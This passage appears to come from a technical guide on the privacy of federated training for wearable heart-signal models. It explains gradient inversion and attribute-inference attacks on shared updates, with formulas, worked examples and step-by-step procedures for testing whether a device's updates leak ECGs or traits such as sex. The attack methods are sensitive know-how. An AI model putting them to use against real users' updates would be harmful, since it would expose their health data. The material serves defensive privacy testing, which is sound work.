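The network trained on uneven data raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of these beats. That trade-off raises the macro-F1 score, but a cardiologist might not consider it an improvement.

Lin and colleagues didn't train a model on pooled data for comparison, so their results don't show how much federation reduces accuracy. They also assigned heartbeats to clients without regard to whose they were, so one person's heartbeats could end up with many clients. In a real federation of wearables, each client's data would come from a different person, as well as having a different mix of beats.

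#### When federated training brings no benefit

It is unclear from the Cardio-FL results whether the phones need to train at all. Kartali and colleagues treated each of 22 MIT-BIH recordings as a client, trained the encoder and decoder without labels on the first half of each recording, and tested beat classification on the second half. Federated training made the decoder slightly better at rebuilding beats but changed macro-F1 by only 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.28 to +0.37). Training on each recording separately also showed no clear gain in macro-F1, with a change of +0.27 points and an interval that included zero.

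An earlier classifier from the same project, which doesn't learn after installation, had a macro-F1 of 85.5% on the MIT-BIH test recordings, compared with 74.5% for Cardio-FL. It also sends no updates, so on this evidence it would be more accurate and more private. A builder should first compare any federated system with a fixed model like this one.

#### Results from hospitals

Federated training across hospitals has come closer to matching the performance of pooled training. In *Application of federated learning techniques for arrhythmia classification using 12-lead ECG signals*, Jimenez Gutierrez, Hassan and colleagues (2022) trained models on recordings of 43,059 patients from six sources in four countries, and report results comparable to pooled training. Li and colleagues describe a study that used health records from 16 Dutch hospitals to predict deaths after a heart valve procedure.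 The AUC was 0.65 for local models, 0.67 for the federated model and 0.68 for the pooled one.

But joining a federation doesn't always help. In another study in the review, two emergency departments got an AUC of 0.910 from local models and 0.896 from the federated one. Li and colleagues judged 18 of the 22 studies to be at high risk of bias. Eight relied mainly on simulated clients, and only nine used data from real, separate sites.

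### Which of these studies tested for leaks

The arrhythmia, emotion and MIT-BIH studies from 2026 all mention privacy in their titles, but none included a privacy attack. Kartali and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that raw recordings aren't transferred. Lin and colleagues call their work "privacy-aware" because the data stay with the clients. Vincent and colleagues go further and argue that sending updates over the internet wouldn't compromise privacy because the updates contain only weights, but their experiments don't test that claim.

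Wu didn't run an attack either, but acknowledges that someone might reconstruct training data from the updates and that the system has no formal privacy guarantee. Kapsecker and Jonas tested whether their system would run on phones and detect abnormal beats, but didn't measure leakage. All five studies therefore show at most that federated training can work without collecting recordings. A builder who wants to call such a system private has to test the updates and the model separately.

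### Does anyone use this in production?

A general search, which did not cover every maker's documents, found no wearable maker or health study that reports using federated training on heart or pulse data in production. Some may do so without announcing it. The method is in everyday use elsewhere. Liu, Goetz and colleagues give the example of Google's phone keyboard, which learned to predict the next word this way.

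Two large makers describe central collection instead. Apple's *Improve Health & Activity & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, covers an opt-in programme that may send Apple raw PPG data from the watch, along with details such as age and sex, to develop health features. Apple says that this "does not include personal data". That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that PPG can identify people, at least if "personal data" is used in the GDPR's sense.

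Google's heart-rate model for the Pixel Watch 2 runs on the watch, but Walker, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Pixel Watch* that they trained it on a curated dataset of 10,000 hours from 962 participants. They don't mention federated learning. Running a model on a device keeps new readings there, but you can't tell from that how the company got the training data.

Recent medical reviews also treat federated training as a future possibility. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes it as an approach hospitals could take. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) cites a study with simulated devices and finds too little evidence that federated training improves blood pressure estimates. None of the 22 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had a complete plan for monitoring or updating the model once doctors were using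 it. A production system would need such a plan, and if the model is updated through further federated training, each new round gives the server more to examine.

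## Testing whether shared updates can be turned back into signals

A server operator can keep every update that a client sends during federated training. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker tries to rebuild the client's recordings from those updates. An honest-but-curious operator can attempt this without the client noticing, because it requires only the model the server sent out and the update the client returned.

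### The exact leak in a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, each unit, or neuron, uses all the input numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias:

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + b$$

Training adjusts the bias along with the weights, so the gradient includes a number for it too. Suppose the loss changes $\delta$ times as fast as $z$. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z$ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is $\delta$. Raising $w_1$ by that amount raises $z$ by $x_1$ times as much, so the gradient for $w_1$ is $\delta x_1$. Dividing one by the other leaves the input:

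$$\frac{\partial L / \partial w_1}{\partial L / \partial b} = \frac{\delta x_1}{\delta} = x_1$$

For example, let the input be three measurements from a heart signal, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and let the bias gradient be 0.5. The weight gradients are then (0.10, 0.45, 0.20). The server operator divides each of them by 0.5 and gets (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the original signal.

*Recover User's Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning* credits Phong and colleagues with showing in 2017 that a single neuron's gradients can reveal its input. Longer signals are no safer, since one neuron's gradients are enough to recover all 2,000 measurements in an eight-second ECG sampled at 250 Hz.

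The division gives the signal only if the fully connected layer is the first layer in the network. In a later layer, it gives the output of the earlier layers. The division fails if the bias gradient is zero, which is common in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values of $z$ with zero, because a neuron with a negative $z$ then has no effect on the loss.

### When an update covers several recordings

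Clients usually average the gradients over a batch of windows. Suppose the client adds a second recording, (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), which also has a bias gradient of 0.5 and has weight gradients of (0.20, 0.25, 0.30). The averages over both recordings are (0.15, 0.35, 0.25) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, so the division now gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.5). This is the average of the two recordings, and many other pairs have the same average.

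Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general formula. For a batch of $B$ recordings with bias gradients $\delta_j$, the division returns

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

A recording with a large bias gradient dominates the result. If the second recording's bias gradient were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the division would give about (0.23, 0.83, 0.43), which is close to the first recording. If only one recording in the batch activates a ReLU neuron, the division for that neuron gives that recording exactly.

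According to Diana and colleagues, newer attacks of this type can separate batches of up to 200 inputs without altering the model, if the batch is smaller than the number of values in each input. Raw heart signals easily meet this condition, since even a half-second window at 128 Hz has 64 values. The emotion classifier described earlier reduces each ECG window to nine numbers, so it would not meet the condition with any batch of nine or more.

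### Rebuilding a signal by matching gradients

Many networks don't begin with a fully connected layer, so researchers developed a more general attack called gradient matching. The attacker looks for an input that would have produced the gradient the client sent:

1. Start with a random signal.
2. Run it through the model and compute its gradient.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the client's.
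4. Change the signal slightly to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat, often thousands of times.

In mathematical terms, the attacker minimises

$$D\big(\nabla L(x, y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $g$ is the client's gradient, $x$ the guessed signal, $y$ its label and $D$ a measure of distance. $R$ penalizes signals that look unrealistic, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

A small model shows why the penalty matters. It multiplies one measurement $x$ by a weight of 1, and its target output is 1. With a squared loss, the gradient is $2(x-1)x$. If the true measurement is 3, the client sends a gradient of 12. The attacker tries 2, which gives 4, then 2.5, which gives 7.5, and continues until reaching 3. But an attacker who started from a negative number could end up at −2, which also gives 12. To choose between 3 and −2, the attacker needs other information, such as that the signal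 is never negative.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) made the attack practical for small images. It used the squared difference between the gradients as $D$, had no penalty, and searched for the image and its label together. Huang, Gupta and colleagues report in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that this version worked for batches of up to eight small images on simple networks, but not for large images or for bigger networks with ReLU.

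In 2020, another team found that the attacker can often work out the label before the search. In a typical classifier, the bias gradient for each class in the last layer is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Suppose a model gives a beat a 70% chance of being normal, 20% of being supraventricular and 10% of being ventricular. If the correct label is supraventricular, the three bias gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the only negative one marks the correct label. An update from a single beat can therefore reveal a diagnosis even if nobody can rebuild the waveform.

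Another attack from 2020, *Inverting Gradients*, compared the directions of the two gradients and ignored their lengths. It also penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to discourage speckled images. According to Huang and colleagues, this attack could rebuild one large photograph, or small images from batches of up to 100. The penalty may suit ECGs less well because it tends to reduce the height of narrow spikes such as the QRS complex.

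### What changes for time series

Nearly all of this research used images. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead studied models that forecast time series, such as a household's electricity use. They first tried existing attacks on four forecasting models and four datasets, then designed their own. The server was passive, and the client sent the gradient from a single training step. The main comparison used a batch size of 1, the easiest case for an attacker.

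A forecasting model takes a stretch of past values and predicts the values that follow. The attacker has to recover both stretches, and the trick for finding labels doesn't work because the targets are continuous values instead of a few classes. On the other hand, time series have regularities that an attacker can exploit. TS-Inverse adds three terms to the matching loss:

- **Periodicity.** This term penalises differences between values that are one period apart, such as electricity use at the same hour on consecutive days.
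- **Trend.** This term penalises values that stray from a steady trend.
- **Likely range.** The attacker trains a second network on other data to estimate, from the gradient alone, a range for each value. Guesses outside the range incur a penalty.

Meijer and colleagues measured the error with sMAPE, which compares each error with the size of the true value $x_t$ and the rebuilt value $\hat{x}_t$. A common form is

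$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2\,|x_t - \hat{x}_t|}{|x_t| + |\hat{x}_t|}$$

TS-Inverse had errors 2 to 10 times lower than those of earlier attacks. It was least effective against models built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a series one step at a time and retain information from earlier steps. One likely reason is that a GRU uses the same weights at every time step, so its gradient mixes the contributions of all the steps.

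The datasets recorded electricity use and air quality, so the method would need changes for heart signals. Electricity use follows a 24-hour cycle that the attacker knows in advance, while the time between heartbeats varies and the attacker would have to estimate it. A window that holds a single beat contains no repetition. But if the windows in a batch come from one person and the software has aligned them on the R peak, an attacker could penalise differences between windows instead.

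sMAPE would also be a poor measure for ECGs, which spend most of their time near zero. If the true voltage is 0.01 millivolts and the attacker's guess is 0.03, that point adds an error of 1.0. An R peak of 1.00 rebuilt as 0.90 adds only 0.11. An attack could therefore have a bad score even if it recovered the QRS complex well.

### Records that nobody can check by eye

An attacker who reconstructs a row of numbers, such as age, resting heart rate and average RR interval, can't tell by looking whether it is correct, as they usually could with a photograph. In April 2026, Diana and colleagues published an attack on such tables that includes a mathematical check. The attack uses the fact that each ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary. The attacker places many parallel boundaries to divide the space of possible records into slices. An algebraic test then determines whether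 a slice contains exactly one record, and if so, the attacker recovers that record by division.

In experiments, the attack recovered both exact records from large batches and the values the model was learning to predict. It works only if the server alters the model's weights, and it assumes that each client takes one training step using all its data. Still, it shows that replacing a waveform with a table of measurements doesn't make the data safe from gradient inversion.

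A passive attacker has the same problem of checking the result, and a realistic heart signal can be misleading. Some attacks use a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, and search only among its outputs. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, replaced the client's gradient with random noise in one such attack. Given the correct label, the generator still produced a realistic image of the right kind of object. A generator trained on ECGs could likewise produce a plausible heartbeat that isn't based on the client's data.

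### What makes reconstruction harder

**Batch size and input size.** A batch with more windows, or longer ones, gives the attacker more unknown numbers to find. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size times the input size. Their proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped matching loss, which real neural networks don't have, but their image experiments show the same tendency.

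More complex networks were harder to attack. A 50-layer network processing one image at a time protected the images better than an 18-layer network processing batches of 64. Attacks also worked less well on trained models than on untrained ones, because different inputs produce more similar gradients once a model is trained.

Guo and colleagues found that images in a batch were harder to reconstruct when they all had the same label. They attacked batches of four small images and measured the results with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score was 0.74 when all four labels were different and 0.41 when they were the same. When the labels were the same, each image's gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the whole batch's gradient, so the attacker had trouble telling the images apart.

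Many deep networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer using the mean and variance of the current batch. An attacker needs these statistics to reproduce the client's gradient exactly. Huang and colleagues found that the *Inverting Gradients* code supplied them to the attacker. When the attacker had to estimate them, reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost some detail, and a single large image became unrecognisable. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) later described an attack that works while clients update these statistics during training. It uses the updated statistics that clients send with the weights, so a builder can make the attack harder by keeping those statistics on the device.

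**Unknown labels.** Huang and colleagues also found that reconstruction got worse when the attacker had to guess the labels. The methods for working out labels fail if several items in a batch share one. *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021) describes models trained to outline structures in medical scans, with the correct outline as each scan's label. On the more complex models, the attack failed unless the attacker already had that outline.

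**Several local steps.** The server operator sees a client's weights before and after local training, but not the weights in between or which windows went into each batch. *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and Huang, 2022) therefore estimates the average gradient from the total change in weights and combines updates from several rounds. With eight local steps, this attack ran five times as fast as one that simulates every step.

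### Does the attack work in realistic training?

Researchers disagree about whether shared updates can be turned back into signals, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a "hot-button debate topic" in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary federated averaging resists gradient matching by itself. With one local epoch and batches of 16, their attack reached an SSIM of about 0.5 when it simulated the client's training with the correct settings, and 0.15 when it treated the update as a single gradient. The 0.5 figure is usually more relevant because the server normally sets the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

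Following advice to use larger batches can make images easier to reconstruct. In the same experiment, with one epoch, the SSIM was 0.30 for batches of a single image, lower than for batches of 16. For a fixed amount of client data, larger batches mean fewer steps, which probably made the training easier to simulate.

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, ran nine attacks in simulated federated training and conclude that none could effectively expose private data in realistic settings. The most successful one required extra layers that ruined the model's accuracy. But one of their own tests is an exception, and it resembles the case of a small wearable client. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, also succeeded with small clients:

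| Study | Images per client | Local training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | about 5,000 | 1 epoch, batches of 10 | Blocks of colour |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 500 | 1 epoch, batches of 10 | Some images vaguely recognisable |
| Zhu and colleagues, simple network | about 50 | 2 epochs, batches of 10 | High-quality images |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | 50 | 10 epochs, batches of 5 | Over 45% of images recovered |

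Dimitrov and colleagues simulate the client's whole training run, starting from the weights the server sent, and adjust the guessed images until the final weights match those the client returned. Because a client trains on the same images in every epoch, only in a different order, their attack also penalises guesses that differ from one epoch to the next. An earlier attack recovered less than 10% of the images, but the 100 local steps in this test gave little protection against an attack designed for them.

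The successful test by Zhu and colleagues used a network with a single fully connected hidden layer and a very low learning rate. At a low learning rate, the weights barely change between steps, so the total change looks much like one large gradient. The researchers consider such simple networks unlikely in practice because they perform poorly on photographs, with 51% accuracy compared with 86% for a deeper network. That reasoning doesn't apply to heartbeat data, where small networks can work well and the model has to run on a phone or watch.

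These studies are compatible if the amount of data per client determines whether signals can be reconstructed. Reconstruction by a passive server is probably hard when the client is a hospital with thousands of recordings and a deep network, but looks much easier when it is a phone with a few dozen windows and a small network.

### Which limits a wearable escapes

The encoder and decoder in Cardio-FL, the Android prototype described earlier, have 5,524 weights in total. A fully connected network with layers of 68, 32, 16, 32 and 68 numbers has the same number of weights, so Cardio-FL's first layer probably has the exact leak.

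Batching gives much less protection when the inputs are small. A batch of 32 Cardio-FL windows contains 2,176 numbers, fewer than the 3,072 in one small colour photograph of the kind used in these experiments. If the attacked model is a small network without batch normalisation, the attacker also doesn't need to estimate batch statistics.

Unknown labels are less of an obstacle too. Cardio-FL trains without labels, so the attacker doesn't need to work any out. In a system that uses labels, an attacker who assumed every beat was normal would be right for most wearers most of the time.

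The number of local steps still makes it hard to recover each window. A phone with 300 windows holds 20,400 numbers, but one update contains only 5,524, so an attacker can't recover them all from a single update without knowing more about the signal. Over 20 rounds the server receives about 110,000 numbers. If the phone trains on the same windows each time, that is more than enough in principle, though finding the solution could still be very difficult.

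Repetitive beats have similar gradients, which makes it harder to isolate one of them, as in the batches of images with the same label. But someone who wants to identify the wearer doesn't need any particular beat.

#### A typical heartbeat may be enough

If a client's batch contains photographs of 32 different objects, their average is a blur. If it contains 32 heartbeats from one person, lined up on the R peak, their average is a clean picture of that person's typical beat. Suppose each beat $x_j$ consists of a common shape $s$ plus a small difference $d_j$. The $\alpha_j$ in the exact leak always add up to 1, so dividing the gradients gives

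$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j (s + d_j) = s + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

The shape that the beats share comes through at full strength, no matter how many beats are in the batch. Studies of ECG identification suggest that this shape, especially the QRS complex, carries most of the identifying information.

Several local steps don't necessarily prevent this leak. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a neuron's weights by $-\eta \delta x$ and its bias by $-\eta \delta$, so the total weight changes are still weighted sums of the inputs. Suppose the client trains on the first recording from the earlier example, with a bias gradient of 0.5, and then on the second, whose bias gradient is now 0.3 because the model has changed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the total change is (−0.022, −0.060, −0.038) for the weights and −0.08 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.275,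 0.75, 0.475), which is again a mixture of the two recordings. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate, the batch size or the order of the windows to do this.

This calculation has limits of its own:

- Bias gradients can be positive or negative. If they nearly cancel out, the division magnifies the differences between beats and the result may be useless. This becomes more likely as training progresses, so early rounds are probably the most revealing. The attacker can also choose the neurons with the largest bias changes.
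- Some training methods, such as Adam, scale the step for each weight separately. The simple division then no longer gives a weighted average of the inputs.
- Windows cut at arbitrary times don't line up. Their QRS complexes fall in different places, so averaging smears them out.
- If the first layer is convolutional, meaning that it slides a short filter along the signal, the division doesn't return a whole window.

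A shared update could reveal more about a rare abnormal beat than about a normal one. A decoder trained mostly on normal beats rebuilds an abnormal one poorly, which tends to produce a larger gradient and so gives that beat more weight in the update.

More data protects hospital patients because an average over many patients identifies nobody in particular. It doesn't protect a wearer in the same way, because all the beats come from one person, and more of them may even make that person's typical beat clearer.

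### No published reconstruction of an ECG or PPG

A non-exhaustive search of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no study that rebuilt an ECG or PPG from federated updates. The evidence for this risk therefore comes from the mathematics of fully connected layers and from experiments with images, electricity use, air quality and tabular data. The argument about typical heartbeats follows from the formulas but still needs to be tested on real updates.

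Evidence from other wearable sensors is also thin. *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a study of motion-sensor data, notes that no earlier work had examined gradient inversion in that field. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) lists the attack as a risk for ECG models and adds noise during training.

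The lack of a published attack on heart signals is weak evidence of safety, since few people seem to have looked for one. It also leaves a builder with no success rate to quote from the literature. Success rates for attacks on photographs are a poor guide to the risk for watch data, as is a low rate from a deep network when the watch's model is small.

### How to test a federated heart model

The builder can run the attack on volunteers or public recordings, where the true signals are available for comparison:

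1. Give each simulated client recordings from one person, in the amount that a real phone would hold.
2. Train with the real model, batch size, number of local epochs and training method, and save every update.
3. If the model starts with a fully connected layer, divide each neuron's total weight change by its bias change.
4. Run gradient matching with a simulation of the local steps. Give the attacker the settings that the server operator would know, and repeat the search from several random starts.
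5. Compare the results with the client's true windows and with that person's average beat.
6. Enter the rebuilt signals into the identification test, using named recordings from another day.

The comparison needs a control, because any two normal ECGs look somewhat alike. Suppose a rebuilt beat has a correlation of 0.90 with the client's true beat, where 1 would be a perfect match. If an average beat from a public dataset already has a correlation of 0.88 with the true beat, the update has added little. The tester should also run the attack on updates from other people. If it produces much the same heartbeat every time, the result comes from the attacker's assumptions about ECGs.

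The identification test matters more than the visual match, because a rebuilt signal that looks rough can still identify the right person, while one that looks perfect may not identify anyone. The tester should report results separately for each person and for early and late rounds, since an average over the whole run could hide a few wearers who were identifiable from their first update.

If the simple division works, the builder can change the first layer or the training method before trying anything more elaborate. Starting from a model already trained on public ECGs also helps by avoiding the early rounds, when gradients differ most. But these changes defeat only particular attacks, and Dimitrov and colleagues showed how quickly a better attack can overcome an obstacle such as local training.

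## Testing whether shared updates reveal sex, body weight or participation

An attacker who can't rebuild a heartbeat from an update may still be able to tell whether the update came from a man or a woman. Rebuilding a phone's signal windows requires finding thousands of unknown numbers, but inferring sex requires only a consistent difference between men's and women's updates, even if the attacker doesn't know what causes it. The same approach might reveal whether the wearer is overweight or took part in an earlier training round.

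### Why averaging may not hide a shared fact

Averaging over a batch can preserve evidence of the wearer's sex, just as it can preserve the shape of a typical heartbeat. Suppose one number in the gradient averages +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, and its values for single windows vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who guesses sex from whether the number is positive or negative is right 54% of the time with one window. Averaging 400 windows reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and raises the attacker's accuracy to 98%.

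This calculation assumes that every window comes from a different person. On a phone, they all come from one wearer, who may be unusual for their sex. If this number has a standard deviation of 0.1 among people of the same sex, an attacker using it alone can't get above 84%, however many windows the phone uses. But the attacker can combine the thousands of numbers in an update.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of attack. In one experiment, two parties trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. One party used the other's gradients to work out which batches of 32 photos showed people in sunglasses. The AUC was 1.0, although wearing sunglasses had almost no correlation with sex in the dataset.

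The researchers then found that values in the network's lower layers grouped the photos by race, although the training task did not require this. Only the higher layer grouped them by sex. The gradient for a weight depends on the values that enter its layer, so unintended groupings like these affect the update.

The attack could also show when the training data changed. In another test, the attacker's score for one person rose in the rounds when that person's photos were in the training data and fell when they weren't. In a federation training on heart data, a similar change in score might reveal the week when an irregular rhythm or a pregnancy began, but Melis and colleagues didn't test health data of that kind.

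Some researchers use "attribute inference" only when the inferred fact is one of the model's inputs, and call it "property inference" otherwise. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, found that both attacks worked about equally well on tables of personal data. Leaving sex out of a model's inputs therefore doesn't prevent an attacker from inferring it from the updates.

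### How to run the test

This test can use the same recordings as the reconstruction test:

1. Collect recordings from people whose sex you know, and divide the people into an attack group and a test group.
2. Take the shared model from one round and train a separate copy on each person's recordings, with the real learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.
3. Subtract the starting weights from each trained copy to get that person's update.
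4. Train a classifier to predict sex from the attack group's updates.
5. Apply the classifier to the test group and compare its score with the best score from guessing.
6. Repeat this for early and late rounds, and for other facts such as body weight or a diagnosis.

An update usually contains far more numbers than there are people in the attack group, so attackers shorten it first. Melis and colleagues kept only the largest value in each small block of the gradient and gave the result to a random forest with 50 trees. Cardio-FL is a small model that shares 5,524 weights, so the tester could also try the full update.

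The classifier might pick up how much data people have instead of their sex. With Cardio-FL's settings, a phone with 300 windows takes about 30 training steps, while one with 3,000 takes about 280, so its weights will probably move further. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, corrected for this by dividing the total change by the number of steps $T$ and the learning rate $\eta$:

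$$g' = \frac{w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}}}{T\,\eta}$$

Dividing the drop in a weight by the learning rate times the number of steps gives roughly the average gradient per step, so the tester can compare people who wore the sensor for different lengths of time. For example, if a weight falls from 3.0 to 2.4 over 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the result is 0.6 / (30 × 0.01) = 2. The tester should also check that men and women in the test used the same devices. A real attacker could exploit a difference in devices, but it would make it hard to tell whether the heart signal itself was leaking information.

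Accuracy needs adjusting when the groups differ in size. Li and colleagues report the attacker's "advantage", where $p$ is the attack's accuracy and $p^*$ the accuracy of always giving the more common answer:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*}$$

If 63% of the users are men and the attack is right 75% of the time, the advantage is 0.12 / 0.37 = 0.32. The attack makes about a third fewer errors than always answering "male" would.

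High scores are also more likely to occur by chance when the test group is small. With 20 men and 20 women, someone who guessed each person's sex by tossing a coin would get at least 65% right about one time in 25.

### Sex and body weight from motion sensors

The closest evidence for wearables comes from Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*. They trained models to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from the motion sensors of a phone in the front pocket. They used two datasets, MotionSense with 24 people and MobiAct with 58. An attacker tried to infer each person's sex and whether their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was above 25, the usual threshold for being overweight. Jourdan and colleagues describe the groups as balanced, so guessing would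 be right 50% of the time.

On MotionSense, the attack inferred sex with about 90% accuracy. With 24 people, that means about 22 correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate from 73% to 99%. The researchers also report high accuracy for sex on MobiAct and for body mass index on both datasets.

The server in this test departed from the training protocol, so it was not an "honest-but-curious" server. Each phone first trained a model on 80% of its data. To infer sex, the server then averaged only the women's models and sent the result to everyone. Each phone trained this model on its remaining data and returned it, and a random forest classified the updates. Starting from a model averaged from women's phones probably makes the attack easier, because training on a man's data changes it more. An operator who followed the protocol might have less success.

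The server also needed data on the sex of some participants to build the women's model and train the classifier. A watch maker could get this from customer profiles and then apply the classifier to customers who had not given their sex.

The attack became more accurate as the phones trained for more local epochs. Jourdan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits a person more closely the longer it trains on their data. So although extra local steps make it harder to reconstruct single windows, they may make it easier to infer facts about the wearer.

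Feng and colleagues found a difference in the other direction, with the gradient from a single batch revealing more about sex than the weight change from a full epoch in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, they used a learning rate 200 times as high for the single-gradient training, so the number of steps may not explain the difference. A builder should run both the reconstruction test and the attribute test at each setting they are considering.

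### Accent, age and illness from speech models

Like a heart signal, speech is a time series that comes from the body and varies with sex, age and illness. Feng and colleagues attacked models that recognise emotions in speech. They simulated federated training on two public datasets, trained a classifier on the resulting updates, and applied it to updates from a third dataset. The attacker therefore needed only the updates from the federation under attack, not its data.

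The attack inferred the speaker's sex from a single randomly chosen update with 70% to 87% accuracy in a dataset of 91 people, 79% to 95% in a dataset of 10 and 80% to 97% in a dataset of 12. The ranges cover different ways of preparing the speech. Guessing would be right about half the time. The result for 91 people is the most informative, because the researchers split each speaker in the two smaller datasets into ten simulated clients.

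Feng and colleagues rescaled each speaker's inputs to the same mean and spread, but this didn't prevent the leak. Rescaling each person's ECG may not prevent one either.

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tested three large speech-to-text models. Each simulated client trained one of them on a single recording. The attacker reduced every block of weights in the returned model to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, which turned the 244 million weights of the Whisper model into 1,916 numbers. The attacker then averaged these numbers for each group of speakers, using models trained on public recordings from that group, and assigned a new model to the group with the closest average.

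| Fact to infer | People | Guessing | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 200 | 50% | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 men | 50% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Speech disorder (dysarthria) | 15 | 53% | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 24 | 50% | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 24 | 50% | 50% | 54% | 75% |
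| Calm or fearful | 24 | 50% | 46% | 48% | 73% |

The attack was very good at inferring accent and age, though the age test excluded everyone between 25 and 34, which made it easier than real use. The speech disorder results come from only 15 people, eight of whom had the disorder. The attack did little better than guessing at inferring sex. Its best result was 64% in a test group of 50 people, which is compatible with a true rate of 49%.

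That is surprising, because sex is one of the easiest traits to hear in a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned from many men and women, so they needed little adjustment for either. Two of the models had learned mainly from native speakers reading audiobooks, and an unfamiliar accent produced a larger and more distinctive change.

They tested this explanation by first training Wav2Vec2 on 137 recordings covering ten accents. Before this training, the attack identified each of the ten accents at least 90% of the time. Afterwards, it identified none of them more than 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Five accents left out of the extra training remained easy to recognise.

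This may also explain why Feng and colleagues could infer sex so well. Their emotion models were small networks trained from scratch rather than pretrained on a large and varied set of speakers.

For a heart model, the equivalent is to train on a varied public ECG collection before the first federated round. That might make age and sex harder to infer, but it would do less to hide rare heart conditions, which few people in the collection have and which are often what wearers most want to keep private.

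### What an attacker gains from several rounds

An attacker who collects updates over several rounds can combine the guesses. Suppose each guess about a person's sex is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. With five rounds, the majority is right if at least three guesses are:

$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

So five rounds raise the accuracy from 70% to 84%, and 21 rounds would raise it to 97%.

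Li and colleagues combine the probabilities from each round instead of taking a majority vote, which ignores how confident each guess is. If half of all users are women, the attacker can convert each round's probability that someone is a woman into odds and multiply them. For example, probabilities of 70%, 60% and 80% become odds of 2.33, 1.5 and 4. Their product is 14, which corresponds to a probability of 93%. If the groups differ in size, the attacker divides each round's odds by the ratio of women to men among users, multiplies the results, and then multiplies by that ratio once. Otherwise, the ratio would be counted again in every round.

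Both calculations assume the attack's errors are independent, which is unrealistic when the updates come from one wearer. The phone often trains on the same recordings in every round, and the shared model changes only gradually. If a man's heartbeat resembles a typical woman's, the attack will probably misclassify his sex each time.

For example, suppose the attack is right 90% of the time for three-quarters of people and only 10% of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote over five rounds is now right for 99% of the first group but only 1% of the second, or 75% of people overall. More rounds can't raise this further, but they do make the attacker more confident, including about the quarter of people for whom the answer is wrong.

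Li and colleagues found that combining the attacker's guesses from several rounds worked better than using any single round on most datasets. When the attacker had only 100 example records to learn from, however, using ten rounds was no better than using five. Gradients shrink as training progresses, so the later rounds added weak guesses whose errors accumulated. A builder should therefore measure the attack's accuracy for one, five and all rounds instead of calculating it from the single-round result.

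### Keeping some layers on the device

Jourdan and colleagues also tested a defence in which phones shared only the model's two lower, convolutional layers, and each phone trained its own private upper layers. (One caption in the paper swaps the shared and private layers.) This defence cut the accuracy of the attacks on sex and body mass index by 10% to 20%. From 90%, that would leave the attacker at roughly 70% to 80% accuracy, still well above guessing.

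The defence raised the model's average accuracy at recognising activities by 1% on MotionSense and 7% on MobiAct, because each phone could adapt the upper layers to its owner. The model also trained faster, reaching 90% accuracy on MotionSense after 12 rounds, compared with 100 when the phones shared everything. Stopping training at 90% accuracy would give the server far fewer updates to combine.

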